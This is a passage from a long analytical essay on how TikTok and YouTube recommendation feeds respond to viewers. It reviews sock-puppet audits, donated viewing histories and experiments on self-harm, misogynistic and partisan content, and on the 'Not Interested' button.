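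The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022), an earlier report that received wide attention, has the same ambiguity. The Center, a campaigning organisation, opened accounts with a stated age of 13 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and recorded their first 30 minutes on the For You feed. The accounts also liked videos about body image and mental health. According to The Peak's *The dark side of TikTok*, the app recommended content related to self-harm within three minutes and videos about eating disorders within eight.

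The Center's announcement, *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes*, led with the figure of harmful content every 39 seconds. That is about 46 videos per account over half an hour. The Peak describes the recommendations that followed the likes as content about body image and mental health. A video of a doctor explaining how to recover from an eating disorder would fit that description without being harmful. The rate is therefore better evidence that the feed responded to a subject than that it showed something dangerous every 39 seconds.

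#### Videos about suicide

Amnesty used narrower categories, separating sad or depressive videos from those about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. It classed a clip saying that strong people cry at night and smile by day as sad. It put a young person's apparent farewell in the self-harm and suicide category. That video had already reached more than 400,000 users when TikTok recommended it to a test account.

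Two of the three hand-operated accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third received them in under three hours. In the third or fourth hour, both female accounts received videos that named or hinted at methods. In several videos, people announced a plan for that day. None of the videos appeared to come from a mental health professional or a support organisation. Many avoided automated detection by using emojis or replacing letters with numbers, and at least one of the emojis seems to have been used this way for years.

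These results do not depend on where the line is drawn between sadness and harm. They are troubling even without a baseline, since a 13-year-old should not see a video naming a suicide method at all. A baseline would show whether the accounts' viewing caused these recommendations. The evidence for that from the automated accounts is weaker than it was for sadness, because watching self-harm videos led to more recommendations of the same kind, but the response was smaller. That could mean that TikTok removes or demotes many such videos before they reach the feed, or that fewer of them exist. Sad and self-harm videos together made up at most 21.4% of the recommendations in an automated test.

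In a risk assessment published under European law in 2024, TikTok said its measures aimed to prevent concentrated displays of content about subjects such as sadness, grief and loneliness. Amnesty found no sign that anything interrupted the stream of such videos in the accounts it operated by hand. When Amnesty asked in March 2025 what had changed since its first report, TikTok listed well-being measures, most of which Amnesty says already existed in 2023. TikTok did not comment on the second report's findings before publication.

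The self-harm videos that Amnesty's accounts received had fewer views, likes and comments than the benign ones. Personalisation would produce this pattern, but the lower view counts may also mean that fewer people have had the chance to report the videos.

#### Boys and their looks

The Center has since changed its name to the Center for Countering Digital Harm. In December 2026 it published *The Looks Trap*, an investigation of "looksmaxxing", or trying to make one's face and body look better, sometimes by dangerous means. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers created six accounts registered as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. The accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building over two hours of scrolling, and the researchers analysed 6,781 recommended posts.

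The Center's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, says one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. If each account scrolled for the full two hours, it saw about 1,130 posts, or one every 6.4 seconds. At that rate, an account would see about 47 posts in five minutes and 75 in eight. A slower viewer might take half an hour to see as many.

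By the Center's count, one in four posts recommended in the second hour contained material that broke TikTok's policies, including extreme diets, dangerous body modification and self-harm. This is a much stricter test than whether a video is about body image, because it uses TikTok's own rules. If recommended posts were spread evenly over the two hours, roughly 850 of those shown to the six accounts in the second hour broke the rules. The count depends on the Center's reading of those rules, which TikTok's moderators might apply differently.

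According to the campaign page, the accounts also received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations after the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety. The page does not give the number before the change, so the rise could have been from one video to 19 or from 20 to 380. It also does not give a rate for accounts that showed no interest in their looks. Because the accounts liked videos as well as pausing on them, the result cannot show how much of the change a boy would have caused just by watching.

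## Do feeds drift towards more extreme content, or only towards more of the same?

People often call a feed that fills up with one subject a rabbit hole. The phrase covers three separate claims:

- The feed shows more of a topic (concentration).
- It shows harsher or more divisive videos within the topic (escalation).
- It moves towards one side of a dispute (a shift in stance).

Suppose a viewer lingers on videos about vaccines. Her feed could go from 5% vaccine videos to 50% without any of them becoming angrier. It could stay at 5% while calm explanations give way to talk of poison and murder. Or it could increasingly favour one side of the vaccine debate, with or without a change in tone. Finding one of these changes doesn't show that the others have happened.

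### Eight accounts and a war

In late 2023, The Wall Street Journal ran eight automated accounts, registered as 13-year-olds, to see what TikTok showed young users about the Israel-Hamas war. The accounts paused on videos about the conflict, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima, which carried the Journal's report. The Journal counted an account as in a rabbit hole once more than half the videos from 25 before a given point to 25 after it were about the war.

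Five of the eight accounts passed that threshold within 100 videos of their first conflict video, and two more did so within 250. One account used TikTok's restricted mode, which is meant to limit unsuitable content, and its feed still became almost entirely about the war.

The threshold measures only concentration. The gaming accounts that Baumann and colleagues ran would also have met it, since their feeds averaged 67% gaming. The Journal found disturbing material, including end-of-the-world and other alarmist videos that the app showed more than 150 times. But these made up only about 3% of the roughly 4,800 war videos it reviewed, and the Journal did not report whether the share grew as the accounts kept watching.

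Of those war videos, 59% were pro-Palestinian and 15% pro-Israel. These are averages for the whole test, so they cannot show whether the stance shifted during it. The imbalance may match what people were posting, and the Journal noted a similar imbalance on other social media platforms. TikTok replied that it does not promote one side of an issue over another, and that the accounts did not behave like real teenagers.

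### Three kinds of drift in one audit

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues measured concentration and stance separately. They ran 68 automated accounts on TikTok's website from American internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. The topics were the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Most accounts took one side of their topic.

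Each account first searched for phrases such as "proof earth is flat" and watched 25 matching videos to the end, liking and bookmarking each one. After a day's pause, most accounts spent up to about an hour a day in the For You feed for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and transcript to classify whether it matched the account's topic and side. These accounts watched, liked and bookmarked the matches, watched cooking videos in full, and skipped everything else after a second or two.

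The audit defines three kinds of drift, each a change over time in the balance between two groups of videos.

| Kind of drift | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Preference-aligned | Videos of interest (the polarising topic plus cooking) with unrelated videos |
| Polarisation-topic | Videos on the polarising topic with cooking videos |
| Polarisation-stance | Videos supporting one side with videos supporting the other |

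None of these metrics measures escalation, including "polarisation-topic drift", despite its name. Replacing mild flat-earth videos with furious ones would not change a feed's drift score.

The feeds drifted strongly towards the interests the accounts were seeded with. In 32 accounts seeded with both cooking and a polarising topic, videos on those two subjects soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. Seeding the polarising topic again after three days made almost no difference.

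Polarisation-topic drift depended on the subject. Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, had no cooking videos in their seeding phase.

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | Uses of its ten commonest hashtags |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 31.1 million |
| Flat earth | 735 | 0.6 million |
| Vaccines | 126 | 22.3 million |
| Climate change | 6 | 1.2 million |

After the first day, politics made up a steady 60–80% of the feed, apart from two dips. Flat-earth videos became more common at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days. The vaccine and climate accounts' feeds drifted away from those subjects and towards recipes. An appendix gives lower counts for the four topics (3,010, 472, 121 and 3), which would put politics at about 39% of the feed, but the topics rank in the same order.

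Pecher and colleagues call the drift towards cooking a neutralising effect, but their study design may have produced much of it. An account that sees less than one climate video in 15 days has almost no climate content to linger on, while every recipe video it watches makes the recommender more likely to show recipes.

Accounts seeded with one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, and the balance did not change over the 15 days. The results were similar for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. Surprisingly, accounts seeded with flat-earth claims received more debunking videos than accounts seeded with debunking. That would make sense if TikTok had detected the accounts' interest in the subject more clearly than their position on it.

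The only shift in stance came from four accounts that the researchers seeded with both sides of US politics and ran for nine days in January 2026. The left-leaning share of political videos in their feeds rose from about 85% to about 90%, even though the accounts watched both sides. Four accounts are too few to establish a general tendency, and Pecher and colleagues think US events that month may partly explain the result.

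### Harsher videos within a topic

The most detailed evidence of escalation concerns the manosphere, a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist communities. In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) ran ten accounts on blank phones at Dublin City University, five on TikTok and five on YouTube Shorts. On each platform, they used two accounts to search for ordinary subjects such as football and gym tips, two to search for manosphere subjects such as the influencer Andrew Tate, and one as a control. Each account's stated age was 16 or 18.

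A researcher scrolled through eight rounds of 50 videos on each phone. Between rounds, the researcher ran a search, then watched and liked the top five results. During the rounds, the researcher also watched and liked any manosphere, racist or anti-LGBTQ video that appeared in the feed.

By the last round, "toxic" content averaged 72% of the feed on the four active TikTok accounts and 75% on the four Shorts accounts. (The report's summary gives 76% and 78%, which do not match its results for each phone.) On TikTok, the accounts that had searched for football and gaming were shown no less of it than those that had searched for Tate. But the increase is again concentration, since the researchers engaged with every such video they saw.

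The breakdown by type of content is more informative about escalation. Baker and colleagues separated "alpha masculinity" content, which promotes dominance and emotional toughness, from content that explicitly attacks or degrades women. The table shows averages for the two Shorts accounts used to search for manosphere subjects.

| Round | Alpha masculinity | Misogyny and anti-feminism |
|---|---|---|
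| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 59% | 13% |
| 4 | 41% | 24% |
| 6 | 8% | 69% |
| 8 | 1% | 59% |

The feed first filled with a milder form of the subject, then replaced it with a harsher one, which is what escalation would look like. However, the researchers partly caused this shift by searching for "feminist owned" and "Red Pill" along the way and clicking "like" on the results.

The pattern was also far from universal, as misogyny was clearly the largest category at the end on only three of the eight active accounts. One of the Shorts accounts that searched for ordinary subjects was still receiving mostly alpha masculinity content at the end. On a TikTok account with a stated age of 16, misogyny reached 44% of the feed, which then shifted to right-wing American commentary, reaching 78%. Whether that change of subject was also a move towards the extreme depends on how one ranks the two.

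A 2024 British study describes a similar change on TikTok. The researchers used accounts representing types of teenage boys they considered vulnerable to radicalisation, according to the University of Kent's *Social media algorithms amplify misogynistic content to teens*. The feeds began with videos about loneliness or self-improvement, then showed more and more anger and blame directed at women. After five days, they contained four times as many misogynistic videos as at the start.

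These results are more than two years old, and the closest recent test is Danish. According to the newspaper B.T.'s *Unge mænd møder kvindefjendsk indhold efter få minutters scrolling* (2026), researchers created eight TikTok profiles of young men aged 16 to 19 with interests in fitness, dating, investing and gaming. The profiles searched for those interests, interacted with the results, and then scrolled automatically for an hour. The first manosphere video appeared after three minutes on average, and after 21 seconds in one case.

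So TikTok still shows such videos to young men who have not looked for them, but we can't tell from how quickly the first one appears whether a feed gets more extreme. After 21 seconds, the feed has learned little from the viewer's scrolling, so a video that appears that early suggests such material was already common near those interests. It may also be a small part of what most young men watch. In Movember's *Inside the manosphere*, videos showing explicit harm, including misogyny and hate, made up 0.87% of the viewing histories of 142 young men.

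### A tilt that every account receives

The largest test of political stance, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), analysed 323 experiments in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each week for 27 weeks, the team set up 21 new accounts on phones. Most first played up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, while a neutral group in Georgia played none. For the next six days, the accounts played whatever the For You feed recommended.

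*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that accounts seeded with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts seeded with Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did, and much of that opposing content was attack material. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on the Republican accounts.

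A tilt of this kind is different from fitting a feed to one person. Suppose a feed scores 1 if all its partisan videos favour Republicans and −1 if they all favour Democrats. In an invented example, a Republican-seeded account scores 0.6 and a Democratic-seeded account −0.2:

Republican-seeded: 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6

Democratic-seeded: 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2

The 0.4 changes sign depending on what the account watched, so it reflects personalisation. The 0.2 is the same for both accounts, and a recommender with no data on either viewer could produce it by showing everyone the same slightly Republican mix. This shared tilt matters for elections, but it isn't evidence that the feed has learned what an individual viewer is susceptible to.

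An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), reports that TikTok showed partisan accounts more content from their own side over time. The accounts were new each week, so this trend reflects change over the campaign, not change in any one viewer's feed. Within a single run, political content jumped after the seeding, then declined as the accounts watched whatever came next, though it stayed well above the neutral accounts' level.

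Both groups also saw more attacks than praise. This alone doesn't show escalation, because the attacks may not have increased over time, and political videos in general may be mostly attacks.

The two audits of US politics found opposite leanings. The feeds leaned Republican in 2024, while the four accounts that watched both sides in January 2026 received mostly left-leaning videos. The methods were very different, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they don't support the idea that TikTok always pushes people towards the same side.

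### Supply, popularity or inference?

The abundance and popularity of extreme videos cannot explain concentration. Accounts running in the same week and state draw on the same supply, yet the Republican and Democratic accounts received different feeds. Feeds also diverged between accounts that lingered on mental health videos and those that skipped them. Concentration is therefore the best supported of the three claims. It requires the recommender to respond to the individual account, and it appears for gaming and food as well as for war and depression.

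The supply of videos on a topic still affects how much of a feed it can fill, but hashtag popularity is a poor guide to this. Vaccines and US politics have broadly similar hashtag totals, yet Pecher and colleagues' political accounts received 40 times as many videos on their topic as the vaccine accounts did on theirs. Flat earth had the least popular hashtags of the four topics and still came second. However, the totals cover all years, so many of the vaccine videos may be old. TikTok may also hold back some subjects deliberately. While choosing search phrases, the researchers found that it often refused to show results about climate change.

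Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the partisan tilt. They built 48 models of a feed that chose videos by public measures such as likes, shares, comments and follower counts. The real feeds leaned Republican by about 0.2 on the scale above, further than any of the models, and most of the models leaned Democratic. But the models left out watch time, which isn't public and is probably a better guide to what the recommender promotes. The team calculated that a hidden measure could explain the tilt only if it differed between the parties by 98 times as much as likes did. That may not rule out watch time, because if the gap in likes is tiny, a gap 98 times as large may not be very large.

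Watch time could also explain why Democratic accounts received so many attacks on their own party. Real Democrats may find it hard to swipe away from such videos, and the recommender could apply that pattern to any account that resembles theirs. Ibrahim and colleagues found no unusual interest of this kind in the comments, but someone can watch an attack to the end without commenting. The test accounts watched every video, so their own viewing could not have revealed a special weakness for attacks.

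The supply of clips is the hardest explanation to rule out when a feed appears to escalate. Tate's own accounts were inactive when Baker and colleagues collected their data, yet he appeared 582 times on the Shorts accounts and about 90 times on the TikTok accounts, mostly because other users had reposted his clips. When one influencer's clips are that common, a feed that selects only for more of the same subject will keep showing him, however harsh he is.

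A more direct test would use accounts that linger on the mild videos in a topic and skip the harsh ones. If the share of harsh videos still grew, the feed would be escalating despite the viewer's behaviour. The Dublin researchers liked mild and harsh videos alike, so their feeds may have become harsher because the accounts did nothing to steer them away from harsh videos.

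## Do test accounts describe what real viewers see?

In the Dublin experiment, the researcher liked every manosphere video that appeared in the feed, which few teenage boys would do. TikTok made this objection to The Wall Street Journal's bots in 2021, as 9to5Mac reported, and again to the newspaper's later test accounts. A person might get bored or stop watching, unlike a program set to linger on every sad video.

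Researchers largely agree with TikTok that test accounts don't closely resemble real ones. Mosnar and colleagues describe simulated behaviour as "often very artificial and unrealistic". *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising TikTok shows to minors, notes that each of its simulated teenagers had a single interest, whereas real ones have several that overlap. Its accounts were also new, and the feed may treat someone with a long history differently. In the experiment by Jamie and colleagues, even a skip took about seven seconds, which is longer than around half of the views in the British teenagers' histories.

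Avoiding TikTok's bot detection also makes test accounts behave oddly. Those run by Ibrahim and colleagues watched ten videos, did nothing for an hour, then watched ten more.

The account kentucky_96 still showed that one pattern of watching can lead to a feed in which 93% of the videos are sad. It could not show how many people watch that way, or what happens to people who do so only on some evenings.

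### Which audits isolate watch time

Test accounts also send different signals than people do. Narayanan estimates that viewers like about one video in twenty, while many test accounts liked every video on their topic. The table starts with the audits that relied on watching and skipping.

| Audit | Signals sent | Length of run | Baseline account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, 2021 | Pausing, rewatching | At least 224 videos for kentucky_96 | None reported |
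| Amnesty, by hand | Watching twice, skipping | 3–4 hours | No |
| Amnesty, copied histories | Copied watching record | 150–393 videos, then 201 recommendations | Yes |
| Dagtas and colleagues (YouTube Shorts) | Watching for longer | 50 videos | Yes, equal time on every video |
| Kaplan and colleagues | A search, then watching and skipping | 25 search results, then 200 videos | Yes |
| Jamie and colleagues | Searches on day one, then watching and skipping | 40 videos a day for a week | Passive accounts, which had also searched |
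| Ibrahim and colleagues | Playing partisan videos, then everything | One week | Yes, in Georgia |
| Boeker and Urman | Watching, liking and following, tested separately | About 20 sessions | Yes |
| Mosnar and colleagues | Watching, liking and following, tested separately | 4 sessions of 250 videos | Yes |
| Aarne | Playing twice; likes in one comparison | Under 1 hour to 27 hours | Yes |
| Le and colleagues | Liking, skipping | 100 videos or more | Yes |
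| Baumann and colleagues | Rewatching, liking and following together | About 3,000 videos | No, TikTok removed them |
| Pecher and colleagues | Searching, watching, liking, bookmarking | Up to 15 days | No, cooking served as a comparison topic |
| Baker and colleagues | Searching, watching, liking | 400 videos | Yes |
| *The Looks Trap*, 2026 | Pausing, liking | Two hours | None reported |

Several of these tests isolate watch time and have a baseline, which is enough to show that watching alone can steer a feed. The separate tests by Mosnar and colleagues are less useful for ranking the signals, because TikTok's records for most of their accounts were missing the likes and follows. The audits that combined watching with likes or follows may overstate how much the feed changes for someone who only watches.

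### What people's own records show

The two best-known studies of real TikTok histories use data from the same 347 donors. The data is now at least about four years old, so it describes an earlier version of the feed.

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, by Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, covers 9.2 million views by users who donated their data. These users left 55% of recommended videos before the end, mostly before the halfway point. That share stayed stable over time, even though the number of videos they watched each day doubled after 80 days. Judged by completion, the feed did not get better at choosing videos for them. The increase in viewing may partly reflect who donates, since people who tried the app and gave it up are unlikely to appear in the sample.

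In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tried to work out which videos the feed chose because of a person's earlier behaviour. They took the first 1,000 videos of 220 donors and looked for links to earlier videos. If the woman on the bus finished a clip tagged "dumplings", for example, any of the next 50 videos with the same hashtag would count as exploitation. So would a video from a creator who had appeared in the previous 50.

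By these rules, a little over half of the videos counted as exploitation. But some links arise by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between donors, about 20% still qualified, so they put the personalised share at 30–50%.

They also ran five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed regardless of topic, and 31% of their videos qualified. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance leaves 11 percentage points for the bots and at least 30 for the donors. Test accounts can therefore understate personalisation as well as exaggerate it, depending on the rule they follow.

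Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that liking and following were the main drivers of personalisation, but that result comes partly from their method. The quarter of donors with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. Since every like creates new links for the method to find, people who like more would score higher on personalisation even if the recommender ignored likes.

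More recent records show that what people watch changes a lot from day to day. Masood and colleagues used software to sort 2.65 million videos from 100 donors into 100 clusters of similar content. On an average day, a donor received videos from about 52 clusters but spent half their viewing time on five. Most of those five changed by the next day, and over six months a donor's top five clusters made up only 22% of their viewing time. By contrast, gaming videos made up about two-thirds of what Baumann and colleagues' gaming accounts received throughout a week.

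The clusters are a rough guide to subject matter, however. One consists of people talking into microphones, and another of people talking to the camera while they cook. A viewer could watch videos about loneliness every day for a month that fell into different clusters, because some were interviews and others showed someone talking while cooking.

Masood and colleagues also tried to predict whether a person would watch more than 10% of a video, using the video's content and the person's history. Their best model was right about 70% of the time. TikTok has far more data and presumably does better, but anyone who knows the rule a test account follows can predict its behaviour almost perfectly.

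### The Washington Post's measure of stickiness

In 2025 The Washington Post used real users' TikTok histories to examine whether some topics are harder to get rid of than others. It collected records from 1,100 readers, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?*, and included nearly 900 of those readers in this analysis. Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* describes the project as an alternative to earlier journalism that relied on small samples or sock puppets.

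The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* reprints the Post's article, including its method. The Post downloaded the 14.8 million videos its readers had been shown and sorted them into topics by keywords in the speech and on-screen text. For each video about mental health, it counted how many of the viewer's previous 50 videos and next 50 videos were on the same topic. It then averaged the change separately for videos people watched at least 90% of the way through and videos they skipped.

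Suppose the woman on the bus watched a mental health video to the end. If three of the 50 videos before it and five of the 50 after it were also about mental health, that view would count as a rise of two. If she skipped another mental health video, with five in the 50 before it and four in the 50 after it, the skip would count as a fall of one. At those rates, it would take two skips to cancel one full view.

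The Post's average was 2.2 skips for mental health, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics. One way to see what this means is to ask how much of a topic a person can watch before it starts to grow. If the effects simply add up, and one full view counts as much as 2.2 skips, the topic holds steady when she watches a share p of the videos and

2.2 × p = 1 − p,

which gives p ≈ 31%. For cats the same sum gives 43%. Someone who watches 40% of the videos on each topic and skips the rest would therefore see more and more about mental health and fewer and fewer cats.

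That matches the experience of Amy Russell, a 35-year-old in the article. TikTok videos about ADHD led her to seek a diagnosis, which she says changed her life for the better. Afterwards the videos kept appearing even though she scrolled past them, and about one in 11 videos in her feed were about mental health. She said the cat videos she wanted "disappear really quickly".

#### Why the measure is correlational

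TikTok's spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, called the method incomplete and said it did not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The article reports no alternative figures from the company. The results still call for caution, because the Post observed what people chose to watch rather than assigning it.

A person who watches one video about anxiety to the end is probably in a mood to watch the next one too. The following 50 videos then reflect several full views, so the measured effect of each view includes part of the others' effect. She may also have searched for "panic attack" that evening, which could fill her feed with such videos even if the recommender didn't use her watch time.

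Skips are also hard to interpret. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on a parallel project, suggested that mental health may be a subject people want only sometimes. If so, a skip may just mean that the viewer doesn't want it at that moment, and a recommender that gave the skip little weight would be predicting correctly. Stevie Chancellor of the University of Minnesota suggested a possible commercial explanation, that people who see these videos may stay longer or spend more later.

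The experiment by Jamie and colleagues avoids most of these problems because the researchers decided what each account watched. Engaged accounts received 25 to 29 percentage points more mental health videos than passive ones, while avoidant accounts received only five to eight points fewer. This fits the Post's finding that watching a video in full changes the feed more than skipping one. But the measured share for avoidant accounts was already close to the false-alarm rate, so it had little room to fall. The experiment also tested only mental health videos, so it can't confirm that they persist in a feed more than cat videos do.

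The Post's readers volunteered, and people who worry about their feeds may have been more willing to take part, so the sample may not represent all TikTok users. But that alone would not explain why cat videos disappeared from the same people's feeds more easily than mental health videos did.

### Separating what people choose from what the system pushes

Studies of YouTube also got conflicting results from bots and people. Bots that blindly followed recommendations ended up with more partisan or conspiratorial videos, but people's browsing records suggested that recommendations were not the main route to such material. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

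The simulation had 600 users, from far left to far right, and 600 items in five political categories. Extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The simulated recommender offered each user 20 items that similar users had consumed. When users picked at random from these, recommendations drifted towards the extremes. For those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked by their own tastes, they consumed no more extreme material than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue, and on average less.

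Horta Ribeiro and colleagues define amplification by comparing what people consume with what they would pick for themselves if they could see everything, rather than by measuring a rise above a baseline account's share. If a quarter of someone's picks would be left-wing but half of what she consumes is, the system has amplified left-wing content for her. By this definition, a feed that shows a keen chess player a lot of chess may not be amplifying anything.

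The drift in the simulation came from how niche the items were, not from their politics, so a niche topic like Japanese carpentry could produce the same pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the two findings can coexist, but doesn't establish that this happened on YouTube.

#### Bots that inherit a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) investigated this question on YouTube itself in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories, most of them with far-right content, from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans.

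For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one chose the top suggestion beside the video, one chose a random suggestion from the same list, and one chose a random recommendation from the home page. The researchers took the partisanship of the videos the person watched, subtracted that of the videos these three bots watched, and attributed the difference to the person's own preferences.

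On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the people had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The bots' videos also did not become more partisan over time. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the home page, especially for bots with a long history.

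The subtraction doesn't fully separate the person's choices from YouTube's influence. She may have found many of her next 60 videos through recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have shaped her tastes. The experiment shows that people went further than YouTube's suggestions would have taken them from that point, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

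### Is there an equivalent for short video?

These results do not transfer directly to TikTok, where viewers choose how long to stay on each video rather than picking videos from a list. A bot also cannot easily repeat a real person's session, because it cannot control which videos the feed plays.

No full equivalent seems to exist yet, but Kaplan and colleagues have built most of what it would need by giving several accounts the same copied history and then making them behave differently. In their work and Amnesty's, however, the original history came from a test account. With donated histories, researchers could make several copies of a real person's account, have one continue as she did, and have the others respond to the feed by fixed rules. They would have to estimate her watch times from the gaps between videos, and some of the videos would no longer be available. Hosseinmardi and Ghasemian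 also worked on the 2026 mental health audit, which used new accounts and invented rules.

Other researchers have changed the feeds of real people instead. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users through one week with their normal feed and then one with a less personalised feed. In the second week they opened the app less often and spent less time on it, and they found their use more controlled but less enjoyable. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change could come from being in a study or from something else that happened in the second week.

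*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an earlier experiment on Douyin in which researchers paid some participants to switch personalisation off for four weeks. Compared with a control group, these participants used the app significantly less afterwards and said they worked or studied more efficiently. At SIPS (2025), a psychology conference in Budapest, researchers described a larger trial, then under way, in which about 700 TikTok users either kept their usual feed or turned personalisation off for two weeks.

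Masood and colleagues secretly removed random videos from people's feeds during a ten-minute session. Removing 5% made no detectable difference, but removing 30% lowered the average engagement rating from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7. They think the order of the videos matters, perhaps because TikTok spaces similar ones apart.

These experiments support the claim that personalisation holds real people's attention, which tests with bots could not establish. They don't show whether it also leads some of those people towards sad or extreme videos.

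### What carries over to people

Lingering on a subject should bring a real viewer more of it than skipping does, as it did for the test accounts. A copied log of views was enough to reproduce a cooking feed, so a person with a similar log should get a similar feed.

These speeds probably don't apply to real viewers, because a program gives much clearer evidence than a person. In the worked example, an account that lingered every time would be identified after five sad videos, compared with 11 or 12 for a typical strong responder. But real viewers can send signals that many programs did not, such as searches and shares, which could speed up the process again.

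The highest percentages from test accounts are the results least likely to apply to real viewers. A feed that stays at 93% on one theme is hard to reconcile with donors whose main topics change from day to day. But a few donors could easily have feeds like that without changing the average much. If one of the 347 donors had a feed that was 93% sad, the average would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

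The donors also tend to be older than the viewers simulated in the most alarming tests. All the donors in Masood and colleagues' study were adults, whereas Amnesty and *The Looks Trap* used accounts registered as 13-year-olds. Revealing Reality did obtain real histories from 14- to 16-year-olds, but from only seven of them.

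## Can viewers, companies or regulators undo what the feed has inferred?

An inference from watch time is a prediction, so later behaviour can reverse it, but fully correcting a wrong guess can take much longer than making it. In the worked example about sad videos, suppose the estimated probability that a viewer is a strong responder has risen from 2% to 90%. She would have to skip about eight sad videos in a row to bring it back to 2%. If sad videos fill a fifth of her feed, she will see eight of them in about 40 videos. But the feed shows her fewer as the estimate falls, and at their original share of 1.5%, she would have to go through more than 500 videos to see eight sad ones.

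Real viewers rarely skip so consistently. In The Washington Post's analysis, it took 2.2 skips to offset one full view of a mental health video. TikTok offers more direct tools, including the "Not Interested" button, keyword filters and a way to refresh the For You feed. Viewers can't easily tell whether these tools work, because they never see the feed they would have had without them.

### Skipping compared with "Not Interested"

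Kaplan and colleagues developed a copying technique that makes that comparison possible. If two accounts have the same history, and one skips every cooking video while the other keeps watching them, any later difference comes from that choice or from the randomness of the feed.

In the experiment that Kaplan and colleagues published in May 2026, they gave accounts an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting and then tried to remove it. They chose cooking as a mostly harmless subject. Fitness videos can promote unrealistic bodies and betting videos can encourage gambling, and TikTok's rules limit when both kinds of content may appear. The researchers ran the experiment five times per topic, in three phases of 200 videos:

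1. One account searched for the topic and watched 25 results. It then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything.
2. The researchers copied the first account's feed history to four new accounts. Two of these skipped every video. The other two watched the videos on the topic, then marked each one "Not Interested".
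3. One account from each pair went back to watching the topic, while the other continued to reject it.

The first phase worked about as well for a rare topic as for a common one. Sports betting and cooking each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%, though betting and fitness each made up only 1.5% of the baseline accounts' feeds. Betting videos were about 30 times as common on the account that watched them as on the baseline accounts, despite TikTok's restrictions on gambling content.

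Before doing all 15 experiments, Kaplan and colleagues ran a simpler test on cooking alone. They used two copied accounts for each response and collected 200 videos from each account.

| What the copied accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in their feeds |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cooking videos roughly halved the number that appeared, and the button reduced it to a level statistically indistinguishable from a feed with no personalisation. The two accounts that used the button received 19 cooking videos between them, so each pressed it only about ten times in 200 videos.

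The accounts that kept watching received a smaller share of cooking videos than the 44.5% in the first phase. One likely reason is that the researchers could copy only the videos watched in the feed, not the 25 search results.

The accounts that pressed "Not Interested" had first watched the video, so the button outweighed a signal that normally brings more of the same. Someone like the man in the earlier example, who finds it hard to swipe away from a person crying on camera, may not be able to control how long he looks. He can still use the button afterwards to indicate that he doesn't want such videos, although it is easy to miss.

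### How often the topic came back

The full experiment gave less consistent results. The table counts the runs in which each difference was statistically significant.

| Topic | "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
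| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The "Not Interested" button worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs and about equally well in the other five. Once an account resumed watching, the topic returned in 11 runs after skipping but in only five after using the button. An explicit rejection therefore seems to last longer. Five runs per topic are too few to compare the topics with confidence.

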